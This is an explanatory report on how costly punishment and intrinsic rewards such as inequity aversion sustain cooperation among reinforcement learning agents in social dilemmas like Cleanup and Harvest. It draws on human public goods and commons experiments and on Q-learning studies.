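# Punishment and Intrinsic Reward as Ways to Sustain Cooperation Among Reinforcement Learning Agents

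## What is the problem that punishment and intrinsic reward are meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, called the agent, that takes actions in an environment. Each action changes the state of the environment, and the agent may then receive a number called the reward. The agent has to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it observes, that maximizes its expected return. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than early ones.

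When several agents learn in the same environment and each pursues its own reward, they often deplete a shared resource or neglect a chore on which they all depend. This report covers two remedies. One lets agents punish each other by giving up some of their own reward. The other changes the reward each agent learns from, for example by reducing it when the agent earns far more than its neighbours.

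### Social dilemmas, in one move and in many

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if all do so. The textbook cases are games in which two players each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set out three of them, with these payoffs to the player who is choosing:

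| Game | Cooperate, other defects | Defect, other defects | Cooperate, other cooperates | Defect, other cooperates | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | fear |

Greed means that an agent gets a higher payoff by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating with one (4 rather than 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma). Fear means that an agent gets a higher payoff by defecting against a defector than by cooperating with one (1 rather than 0). Both words refer to differences between payoffs, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a paper on cooperation among organisations, explicitly says they do not refer to emotions.

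Overfishing a lake takes many actions, though, and a table of four payoffs leaves out most of what makes a real dilemma hard. The usual model for dilemmas that unfold over time is the Markov game. At every step the world is in some state, each player sees only part of it, and all players act. Their joint action, together with chance, determines the next state and a separate reward for each player. None of the available actions is "cooperate". An agent can step left or right, turn, and perhaps fire a beam, and it has to learn to combine these actions into behaviour that an observer could call cooperative or selfish.

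Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. Since policies can be more or less cooperative, they suggest measuring some behaviour, such as how often an agent fires at its rivals, and setting two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the higher one as defecting, and those in between as neither. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game in which the long-run payoffs of cooperating and defecting policies have the same structure as the payoffs in the table.

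Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition from two players to any number. Let *k* be the number of *other* players who cooperate, C(*k*) the average payoff to a player who joins them, and D(*k*) the average payoff to a player who defects. A game with *N* players is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

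- C(*N*−1) > D(0). Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
- C(*N*−1) > C(0). A cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors.
- D(*k*) > C(*k*) when *k* is small (fear), or when *k* is large (greed), or both.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows these conditions by plotting C and D as two curves, with *k* on the horizontal axis. The first condition holds if the right end of the cooperators' curve is higher than the left end of the defectors' curve, and the second holds if the cooperators' curve ends higher than it began. There is fear if the defectors' curve is the higher one at the left end, and greed if it is the higher one at the right end. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is higher everywhere, so each player does better to defect whatever the other does, and both get D(0) = 1 when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.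 In Stag Hunt the curves cross, which leaves two stable outcomes, all cooperating and all defecting. The curves also cross in Chicken, but its stable outcomes have one player cooperating and the other exploiting it.

The agents in the early gridworld experiments are independent learners. Each learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment, without reasoning about what they are learning. Leibo and colleagues call this a kind of bounded rationality, adopted to keep the learning tractable. The drawback is that each agent's environment keeps changing as the others change their behaviour.

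### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of the evidence comes from two games, each played on a two-dimensional grid where agents see only the area around them. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents play, an agent earns one point for each apple it eats, and a Harvest episode lasts 1,000 steps before the world resets.

In **Cleanup**, apples grow in an orchard watered by a river. Waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the surface. Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up, and stop appearing at 40%. Each episode starts at that level, so no apples appear until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and an agent at the river is away from the orchard, so the apples that appear because of its work go to whichever agents are there.

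In **Harvest**, apples grow back without any work from the agents, at a rate that depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. With three or more such neighbours, the chance of regrowth is 0.05 per step, with two it is 0.02, with one 0.005, and with none it is zero. If the neighbours remain, an apple takes an average of 20, 50 or 200 steps to grow back. Once a patch is empty, it stays empty for the rest of the episode. A sustainable policy picks from dense patches and spares sparse ones, so Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, count an agent as cooperating in Harvest if it leaves apples alone where they are sparse.

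Cleanup is a public goods dilemma because an individual has to give up time it could spend collecting apples to provide something everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma because an individual has to hold back from using up something everyone shares. The difference matters for learning because an agent cooperates in Cleanup by taking an action, but in Harvest by refraining from one.

Researchers cannot derive the Schelling curves of such games analytically, so they estimate them by training cooperators and defectors and mixing them in groups. Hughes and colleagues trained cooperators in Harvest by barring some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they created free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward to encourage them to cooperate. Both games met the conditions. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) estimated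 the curves in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these and other games, using agents trained on the whole group's reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. Over 30 episodes, they found fear in Harvest and greed in Cleanup. In the open version of Harvest, a single defector does severe damage because it takes the last apple of a patch, so an agent that holds back near it gains nothing by doing so. In Cleanup, apples grow only when at least three agents are cleaning, and once enough others are cleaning, an agent gains by staying in the orchard. The curves depend on the chosen policies as much as on the rules of the game, so a differently trained set of cooperators could shift them.

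Independent learners do fall into both traps. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, agents trained on their own rewards ended with a return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open Harvest. The obvious fix, giving every agent the group's total reward, raised these returns to 970 and 420. But an agent whose reward depends on everyone's actions has trouble learning what its own actions contributed, and it may sit idle while others earn the reward (the "lazy agent" problem). Hughes and colleagues also object that a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, and that a shared reward avoids the question of how cooperation could arise among separate individuals, which is what they want to explain.

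The games are still useful for testing newer kinds of agent. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put language models into versions with hidden rules. Most teams increasingly left the cleaning to a few members, and every team exhausted its orchard.

### Fines and time-outs

In both games, each agent can also fire a beam at the others, but the beam's effect differs between papers. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, a hit fines the target 50 points and takes 1 point from the agent that fired, while a miss has no penalty. One hit therefore cancels the reward from fifty apples. This is the simplest form of costly punishment, because it deducts points directly and leaves the apples and the river unchanged.

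In Harvest's predecessor, described in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the beam gives its target a time-out instead of a fine. The target is removed from the game for 25 steps, and neither agent gains or loses points directly. The target misses the apples it would have eaten during that time, and the agent that fired the beam loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. Perolat and colleagues preferred the time-out because they considered it more realistic than a fine, since it affects what happens in the game and not only the scores.

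Whether the punishment beam imposes a fine or a time-out affects what an experiment can show. A fine can save the orchard only by changing agents' behaviour. A time-out also temporarily stops an agent from harvesting, so the orchard may recover even if no agent has learned restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in Harvest to this kind of exclusion.

Some versions combine a reward penalty with temporary removal. In the Cleanup of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an agent that hits another loses 1 point, while the target loses 50 and is removed for 25 steps. Agents also lose a point each time they use the cleaning beam. Demir and colleagues use a version of Harvest with ten agents and a time-out beam. Apple regrowth rates also vary. With two apples nearby, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.02 in the Harvest of Hughes and colleagues but 0.01 in that of Perolat and colleagues.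 Raw scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, even when the game has the same name.

### Measuring how a group fares

A single agent's score is a poor measure of how its group is doing. Perolat and colleagues point out that agents can get steadily better at harvesting while everyone's return falls, because better harvesters empty the orchard sooner. They introduced several measures of the group as a whole, three of which recur throughout this literature.

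*Collective return* is the total reward the group earns in an episode, which some papers divide by the number of steps. The total includes fines. Under the rules of Hughes and colleagues, a successful hit lowers it by 51 points, so a group can eat many apples and still have a low collective return. They therefore report apples eaten separately in Harvest.

*Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For *N* agents with returns R₁ to R*ₙ*, the formula sums the absolute differences in return over all ordered pairs of agents, divides by 2*N* times the total return, and subtracts the result from one. Equal returns give 1. If one agent out of five collects everything, the result is 0.2. The formula assumes that no return is negative, but heavy fines can make returns negative.

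*Sustainability* is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. It is near 500 if agents collect apples at a steady rate over 1,000 steps, but about 100 if they finish the orchard at a steady rate by step 200. In experiments with a time-out beam, researchers often add *peace*, the average number of agents not serving a time-out. In Cleanup, they count the waste cleared.

### Delay, and what the two remedies change

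Hughes and colleagues name two obstacles to cooperation in these games. The first is collective action, the conflict of incentives described so far, and the second is temporal credit assignment, which means learning which earlier action caused a later reward or loss. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961, asking how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that the problem is hard because feedback tends to be late and noisy, with little indication of its cause.

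An agent in Harvest that picks one of the last two apples in a patch gets its point immediately, but the patch then regrows more slowly, with an average wait of something like 200 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the default of Perolat and colleagues, an apple 200 steps away is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13 of an apple now. With five agents competing for it, the picker could expect perhaps a fifth of that. Even this small loss is hard to trace, because the other four agents have been eating, moving and learning in the meantime. Perolat and colleagues found that a solitary agent on a small map learns to harvest sustainably, so the problem comes from delay combined with the presence of other agents, not from delay alone. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma *intertemporal* when defecting is the best policy over any short enough horizon, and both Cleanup and Harvest are of this type.

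Punishment changes the part of a defector's reward that depends on other agents. The defector still gets one point from the environment for the apple, but if another agent fines it, it loses 50 points within a few steps of defecting. The loss is large and comes soon enough that its cause is still easy to identify.

The other remedy changes what the agent counts as reward. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment, such as the point for an apple. Intrinsic reward is a term added inside the agent, which learns from the sum of the two. The best-known example is inequity aversion, an intrinsic penalty for differences between the agent's own reward and that of others. An agent averse to being ahead starts to lose reward as soon as it has more apples than its neighbours, long before the orchard fails. Hughes and colleagues compare this to an early warning system and argue that much of the benefit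 of inequity aversion comes from its timing.

Both remedies have drawbacks. An agent that fines another gives up a point and a moment of its own harvesting, while the whole group shares the benefit. Inequity aversion requires a designer to decide how heavily to weigh unequal earnings and, in the form that Hughes and colleagues tested, requires every agent to see what all the others have recently earned.

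## Why is punishment thought to be necessary?

Economists usually make the case for punishment with the public goods game, which reduces a dilemma like Cleanup to a single choice. Suppose five players each have 1 unit and either keep it or put it in a common pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed unit becomes 3, but the giver gets back only 0.6 of that and so loses 0.4.

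Each player ends with 3 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a player who keeps its unit while the other four contribute ends with 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the others end with 2.4 each. A player gains 0.4 by keeping its unit however many others contribute, so five selfish players all keep theirs and end with 1 each.

### How large a fine has to be

If players can see who kept their unit and can fine each other, contributing leaves a player better off than defecting once the total expected fines for defecting exceed 0.4. If all four other players punish, each has to fine the defector only a little over 0.1, or a little over 0.2 if they notice the defector only half the time.

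The condition gets harder to meet if players also fine contributors, because deterrence depends on how much more defectors are fined than contributors. If a contributor expects to lose 0.3 in fines, the fines on a defector must exceed 0.7.

When everyone believes that defectors will be fined, everyone contributes and nobody has to pay to fine anyone. But somebody must be willing to impose the fine when a player does defect.

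### Who pays for the punishing

Punishment is also a public good, because the punisher alone bears the cost of imposing a fine while the whole group shares the benefit. This invites second-order free-riding, in which players leave punishment to others but still benefit from the cooperation it sustains. Suppose each of the four others fines a defector 0.15, for a total of 0.6. If one of them stops, the remaining 0.45 still deters defection, so that player saves the cost of punishing and loses nothing. If a second player stops for the same reason, the total drops to 0.3 and defecting becomes profitable again.

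A single player can gain from doing all the punishing if each fine costs the punisher less than the resulting contributions bring in. The punisher gains 0.6 for each round in which the offender contributes instead of keeping. A fine that costs 1 unit therefore leaves the punisher worse off if the offender reforms for only one round, but better off if the offender reforms for two.

Punishment can benefit the group even when it costs the punisher more than it brings back. One more contribution gives each of the other four players 0.6 and costs the offender 0.4, a net gain of 2 for the group. If a fine of 0.5 secures one round of contribution, the group comes out ahead as long as the punisher's cost is below 1.5. A selfish punisher, however, won't pay more than the 0.6 she gets back. When the cost is between 0.6 and 1.5, punishing would help the group, but no selfish player does it. This range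 is wider in larger groups because each player gets a smaller share of a contribution. With thirty players and the same tripled pot, one more contribution brings a lone punisher only 0.1.

Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes a model of irrigation systems with the same requirement: farmers keep water theft in check only if those who watch for thieves gain enough from catching one to make watching worthwhile. For the fining beam of Hughes and colleagues, the gain needed is small. An agent loses 1 point when it hits another with the beam, and it makes up this loss if the hit leads to two extra apples for it.

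In a game with a known last round, selfish players who reason ahead never fine and never contribute, even if the rules allow fines. A fine in the last round cannot secure later contributions, so a selfish player never imposes one, and everyone can defect in that round without being fined. Nothing that happens in the second-to-last round can change this, so fines are pointless there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

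### Do fines raise cooperation among people?

Experiments show that people do not behave like this, and much of the belief in punishment rests on those experiments. Discussions of them tend to mix up three claims: that punishment raises cooperation, that it leaves a group better off even after counting the losses from punishing, and that cooperation cannot last without it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

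The best-known test of whether fines raise cooperation is Fehr and Gächter's (1999) *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Its 112 students played in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order. In the rounds with punishment, subjects saw what each of the others had contributed and could then assign them points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, and later ones cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

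Under these rules, a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 for contributing everything too. If each of the other three spends 1 token to give the free-rider one punishment point, the free-rider's earnings fall to 30.8 tokens, less than contributing would have earned. A lone punisher would pay 4 tokens for the same three points, but would gain 8 tokens in every later round in which the offender contributed everything instead of nothing.

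A selfish person might therefore punish as an investment, if the others do not reason back from the last round. To separate this motive from others, Fehr and Gächter kept some groups together for all ten rounds and reshuffled others every round. These were the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
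|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of subjects contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it.

Reshuffling the groups left a small chance of meeting the same person again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which nobody met anyone twice. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary reshuffled groups. People punished even in the last round, so they cannot have been doing it to get better treatment for themselves. Elster (2005) points out that such punishment, which Ernst Fehr calls altruistic punishment, may benefit third parties, whom the offender treats better in a later game.

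In fixed groups, subjects fined low contributors most heavily. A subject who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 points on average, and those who gave more than the average received far fewer. Of the fined subjects in these groups who had not contributed everything, 89% gave more in the next round, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

Fehr and Gächter think anger is the immediate cause of punishment. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 tokens while the rest gave between 14 and 18, and the average anger was 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Imagined reactions are weaker evidence than tokens actually spent, but they fit the pattern of fines. Fehr and Gächter also cite a theoretical model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which a minority of fair-minded players is enough to enforce full cooperation when punishment is possible.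 Without punishment, a minority of selfish players can ruin cooperation in the model even if most players are fair-minded.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, contributions jumped as soon as a punishment phase began, before anyone had been fined in it, and dropped as soon as it ended. They take this to mean that people expected punishment, and argue that models of purely selfish, backward-looking learning, including reinforcement learning, cannot explain the jump. An independent learner that starts from scratch has no such expectation, so some agents have to give up reward to fine others, perhaps for a long time, before the fines deter anybody.

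### When people punish the contributors

Fehr and Gächter's subjects aimed most of their fines at people who gave too little. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that this pattern is far from universal. They ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Students again played in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target.

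They counted a fine as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. People in every city imposed some of these fines. The fines were rare in Boston and, at the other extreme, common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, people punished those who matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free-riders.

The effect of punishment on cooperation varied widely between cities. Average contributions without and with punishment were 9.3 and 18.0 tokens in Boston, 4.9 and 14.1 in Melbourne, 6.4 and 5.7 in Athens, and 10.0 and 9.9 in Muscat. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though only at a weak level of significance in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its subjects contributed when punishment was possible (a rank correlation of −0.90).

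Punishment may deter free-riding less when contributors are also fined, because a free-rider then avoids fewer fines by starting to contribute. Herrmann and colleagues found that free-riders raised their contributions less per point of punishment in cities where this antisocial punishment was more common. They suggest that weaker deterrence may explain the result, or that people may differ in how ashamed they feel when others fine them.

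Revenge probably accounts for some of the antisocial fines. Across the whole sample, subjects who had received more punishment in one round imposed more antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had fined them, but they would most naturally have suspected the contributors. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against behavior such as tax evasion and fare dodging. But the sample included only 16 groups of students, and the countries differed in many other ways, so this correlation is weak evidence about causes.

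Fines often raise cooperation, sometimes greatly, but only if people aim them mainly at defectors. The rules of the game don't guarantee this, since people in Boston and Athens played by identical rules but aimed their fines differently.

### Does the group end up better off?

Because a fine costs both the target and the punisher, a group can cooperate more and still be poorer. In the earlier five-player example, if only one player contributes without fines, the group has 5 + 2 = 7 units, since each contribution adds a net 2. If fines lead a second player to contribute, that adds another 2 units. But the other three players still defect, and each pays a fine of 1 unit that costs the punishers a third of a unit. The fines and their costs remove 4 units in total, so the group ends up with 5, the same as if nobody had contributed, even though contributions have doubled.

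*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a mathematical model in which players copy those who do better, and an outside institution pays to reward cooperators or punish defectors. Because the institution pays, there is no second-order free-riding, but punishment is still wasteful. If the institution spends θ on each defector and this lowers the defector's payoff by âθ (where â measures how efficient punishment is), society loses (1 + â)θ per defector. More efficient punishment therefore means a bigger loss while any defectors remain. A reward that costs θ and adds *a*θ to a cooperator's payoff directly changes welfare by only (*a* − 1)θ, which is zero if the cooperator gains exactly what the institution spends.

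Punishment can raise welfare only by changing how many people cooperate, and the gain from that change has to exceed the fines. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the best incentive for welfare differs systematically from the best one for cooperation or for the institution's budget.

Some of their results depend on how they add up welfare, though. When a reward is a pure transfer, which wastes nothing in their model, they show that welfare rises with the size of the reward up to a point and then falls, even though cooperation keeps becoming more frequent. Welfare falls because they count it only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors, and a large reward ends that period sooner. A society that went on cooperating afterwards would continue to benefit. The loss of (1 + â)θ per defector does not depend on how they add up welfare.

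In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, punishment lowered earnings at first and raised them later. In the first round, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it, because contributions were still modest and fines were frequent. Punishment gave fixed groups an advantage from the fourth round and reshuffled groups only from the ninth. By the tenth, the advantage was about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in reshuffled ones, because contributions had risen and fines had become rarer, while cooperation without punishment had declined. This suggests that a longer game would favour punishment, but ten rounds cannot show whether the advantage lasts.

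Experiments on a commons gave a worse result. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine each other, and groups that could do both. Ostrom's later chapter gives figures for this line of experiments. Eight subjects each decided how many tokens to invest in harvesting a shared resource, where the group earned most if it invested 36 tokens in total. The harder version gave each subject 25 tokens, so the temptation to overharvest was strong. These are the average net yields in that version, as a percentage of the best possible:

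| What subjects could do | Yield before fines and their costs | Yield after them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Fine, without talking | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
| Talk before every decision | 73 | 73 |
| Talk once, then fine | 85 | 67 |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93 | 90 |

When subjects could fine each other but not talk, the harvest improved, but they were left with less than half of what they would have earned without fines. They mostly fined the heavy harvesters, but Ostrom reports that they overused fines and seemed to take satisfaction in fining people they suspected of having fined them.

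The same fines worked far better when people had talked first, because people who had agreed on a plan knew what counted as breaking it. The groups in the last row, which had voted for fines, broke their agreements only 4% of the time and so needed to spend little on fines. But groups that adopted fines by majority vote may have been more cooperative to begin with. The groups that talked once and then had fines imposed on them are a fairer test. They reached 67%, which is still better than the 55% for groups that talked once without fines.

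The human evidence on net welfare is mixed. Fixed groups in a public goods game made up their losses within a few rounds, but groups that shared a commons without communicating did not. The two designs differ in group size, the kind of dilemma and the price of a fine, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results.

### Can cooperation last without it?

Punishment is thought to be necessary because cooperation often declines in experiments without it. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve public goods experiments without punishment, in which 73% of 1,042 people contributed nothing in the final round. In a study by Herrmann and colleagues, contributions without punishment also declined almost everywhere.

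But these experiments remove nearly every other means people use to get each other to cooperate. Subjects do not know who they are playing with and cannot talk. Fehr and Gächter even shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so that nobody could build a reputation from one round to the next. They wanted to know whether people punish when they have nothing to gain from it. As a result, their experiments show only that cooperation collapses without fines among people who have no other way to sustain it.

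People manage much better when they can talk. In Ostrom's table, groups that talked before every decision reached a yield of 73% without fines, more than groups that talked once and then paid to fine each other. In the easier version, where each subject had 10 tokens, repeated talk raised the yield from 34% to 99%. The subjects did not have to do what they had said they would, and their decisions remained anonymous.

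Part of the benefit of communication might come from working out the best plan together, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Ostrom describes an experiment in which the researcher told subjects who were not communicating which joint strategy would earn the group the most. They changed their harvesting for one round and then went back to their earlier behavior.

Talking also let people express disapproval. Subjects who saw that someone had broken the agreement could scold the group, though they did not know whom to blame. If scolding counts as punishment, these groups did use punishment, but they sustained cooperation without the costly kind, which is enough to refute the claim that cooperation cannot last without fines.

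Talking did not always prevent cheating when there was more to gain from it. With 25 tokens each, subjects who talked before every decision still broke their agreements 13% of the time, and those who had talked only once did so 25% of the time. Fines helped most in this situation, by backing agreements that people had already made. Independent learners in the basic versions of Cleanup and Harvest are more like the subjects who did not talk, because they can fire a beam at each other but cannot agree beforehand on what deserves a hit.

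## Do learning agents discover useful punishment on their own?

Unlike the people in these experiments, a reinforcement learner starts with no information about what a fine is for. Firing the beam is just another action, like stepping or turning, and the agent must learn by trial and error whether it ever leads to more reward.

Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from agents that use Q-learning. For each situation *s* and action *a*, such an agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it knows how afterwards. After each step, it revises the estimate:

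new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is its new situation, and the last term is its estimate for the best action available there. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one at random, in case an action is better than its estimate. When there are too many situations to list in a table, a neural network computes the estimates, and the method is called a deep Q-network.

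### Agents that learned to remove their rivals

Perolat and colleagues gave deep Q-learners a time-out beam in their version of Harvest. The agents' only incentive to use it was to get more apples for themselves. Training went through three phases.

Apples stayed plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes, a phase called naivety. The agents at first wandered at random and ate any apples they found, which already earned the group nearly as much as it would ever earn. As they learned to head for dense patches, they also learned not to use the beam, because they gained nothing by hitting other agents.

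In the next phase, called "tragedy," the agents harvested well enough to empty the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

The beam then became useful because apples were scarce, and an agent that hits a rival beside the last few apples can eat them itself. From about episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity, agents discovered this, first when apples were very scarce and later when they were more and more abundant. Although more and more agents were in time-out, collective return and sustainability rose back to slightly above their original levels. The agents could rediscover the beam partly because they never stopped exploring. With eight actions and ε at its final value of 0.1, an agent still fires at random about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode.

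Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the fighting, which reduced the number of active harvesters to a level the orchard could support. No agent had to learn restraint. Each hit removes its target from the game for 25 steps, so 120 hits in an episode would keep three agents away on average. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents frequently emptied the orchard before the episode ended, and sustainability stayed considerably lower. The rules also don't tie hits to overharvesting, so an agent gains as much by removing a rival that has spared the sparse patches as by removing one that has stripped them.

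Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to drive the others out of a territory. It moved around a smaller part of the map than they did but collected more apples, and it generally kept the stock in its territory healthy while the other eleven exhausted the rest. Like a solitary agent, which also learns to harvest sustainably, it could let apples grow back because others were unlikely to take them. Its restraint therefore depended on first excluding the other agents.

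Exclusion also made agents unequal even when they all had the beam. Perolat and colleagues built maps with four regions enclosed by walls. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up when the regions were equally rich, but never did on a map where one region had denser apples that grew back faster. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

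A Schelling diagram of agents that fire and agents that do not shows that, after 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by firing no matter what the others did. The only stable outcome was therefore for all of them to fire, but the average return was highest when seven agents did not fire. Second-order free-riding leads to too little punishment. A time-out, however, benefits the agent that fires, and here the agents fired more than was good for the group.

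This experiment suggests that selfish learners can discover some useful punishment. They stopped using the beam, started using it again without help, and sustained the orchard longer than agents without a beam. But the result is only weak evidence that they can discover deterrence, in which the threat of punishment changes what others choose to do.

### Why plain learners stop firing

A time-out can benefit the agent that fires because it removes a rival and immediately leaves nearby apples free. A fine leaves the rival in place, so a plain learner will usually stop fining others before it does any good. For example, the beam used by Hughes and colleagues takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from the target for every hit.

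Suppose untrained agents choose at random among eight actions, one of which is to fire a punishing shot. Each agent then fires about 125 times in a 1,000-step episode. If one shot in 25 hits somebody, an agent lands five hits and takes five on average, and it loses 5 points for the hits it lands and 250 for those it takes. Because nobody is aiming, defectors are fined hardly any more than cooperators. Agents may learn to keep away from each other, but they learn almost nothing about overharvesting.

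Meanwhile, each agent is learning how firing affects its own reward. When it hits someone, *r* is −1. To make up for this, the hit would have to lead to a situation *s′* worth at least a point more than the one the agent would otherwise have reached. But immediately after a fine, the apples and the other agents are where they would have been anyway. The estimate for firing at a target within range therefore settles about a point below the estimate for a harmless action such as standing still, and the agent stops firing at such targets.

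The punisher could still gain from firing if the target responded by leaving apples to regrow, but the gain would come late. An apple 200 steps in the future is worth about 0.13 of an apple now, so the punisher needs seven or eight extra apples at that point to make up for the one point it gave up by firing. If five agents share the regrowth equally, one hit has to bring the group about 37 more apples. The other agents would get the same share without firing.

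The target is also unlikely to respond so soon. A learner changes its policy gradually over many episodes, but the return from which the punisher learns includes only rewards from the current episode. If fines in episode 100 help to make a rival more careful by episode 300, no update credits the fines for that change. By then the punisher may well be collecting more apples, but it collects them whether or not it fires in that episode, so its estimate of the value of firing does not improve. This would be different if the target already reacted to a hit within the same episode, but an untrained agent has not yet learned to do that.

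The target also has a credit assignment problem. It may have taken the last apples from a patch, walked off and turned around before the beam hit it. In Q-learning, the loss of 50 points first lowers the estimated value of the most recent action, perhaps the turn, and affects the estimates for earlier actions only through repeated updates. The target can learn to connect the loss with stripping the patch only if other agents fine it many times after that behaviour and seldom at other times.

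Agents have to learn to enforce a rule before others can learn to obey it. Köster and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, observed this order in a foraging game where eating a taboo berry marks an agent as an offender. Punishing an unmarked agent reduced both agents' rewards, and populations largely stopped doing it once their actions became less random. They then got better at punishing marked agents, and only afterwards learned to avoid the berries. But the agents had a reason to keep punishing offenders, because they were rewarded for it. The berries were also abundant, so the game was not a social dilemma.

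### When punishing is a fixed rule

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied how targets respond to punishment by making it automatic, so no agent had to learn to punish. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square lattice, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned nothing, while a defector facing a cooperator earned 1.1 and the cooperator lost 0.1. Each player saw the number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours, and learned whether to cooperate or defect for each possible count.

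In every round, each cooperator has a 20% chance of punishing all the defectors next to it, and players never decide whether to punish. Each punishment reduces the defector's reward by *p* and the cooperator's by *c*. Only cooperators can punish, and they can punish only defectors, so antisocial punishment is impossible. Cooperators also keep punishing even when it lowers their reward, which removes the difficulty of getting learners to punish. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether learners discover punishment on their own.

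Without punishment, about 47% of the players cooperated. Some cooperation among Q-learners is not unusual. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which pairs of Q-learners came to cooperate in this game if they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. Zhao and colleagues chose settings of that kind, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

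When punishers gave up little reward to punish, cooperation rose smoothly as the penalty increased. When they gave up a lot, cooperation jumped suddenly at a threshold. With a loss of 0.4 per punishment, cooperation fell to almost nothing at penalties of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, but at 0.63 it recovered from an early decline and settled at a high level. Just below that threshold, the group cooperated far less than it would have without punishment. Only cooperators bear the loss from punishing, so a player can avoid it by defecting, and many learned to do so.

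The average payoffs help explain why the change is so abrupt. Against a cooperator, a defector earns 1.1 − 0.2*p*, which is less than the cooperator's 1 if *p* is above 0.5. Against a defector, a cooperator earns −0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.18, while a defector earns 0. So with a penalty of 0.6 or more, a player earns more in a single round by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. Punishment has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so the result can depend on how the population starts.

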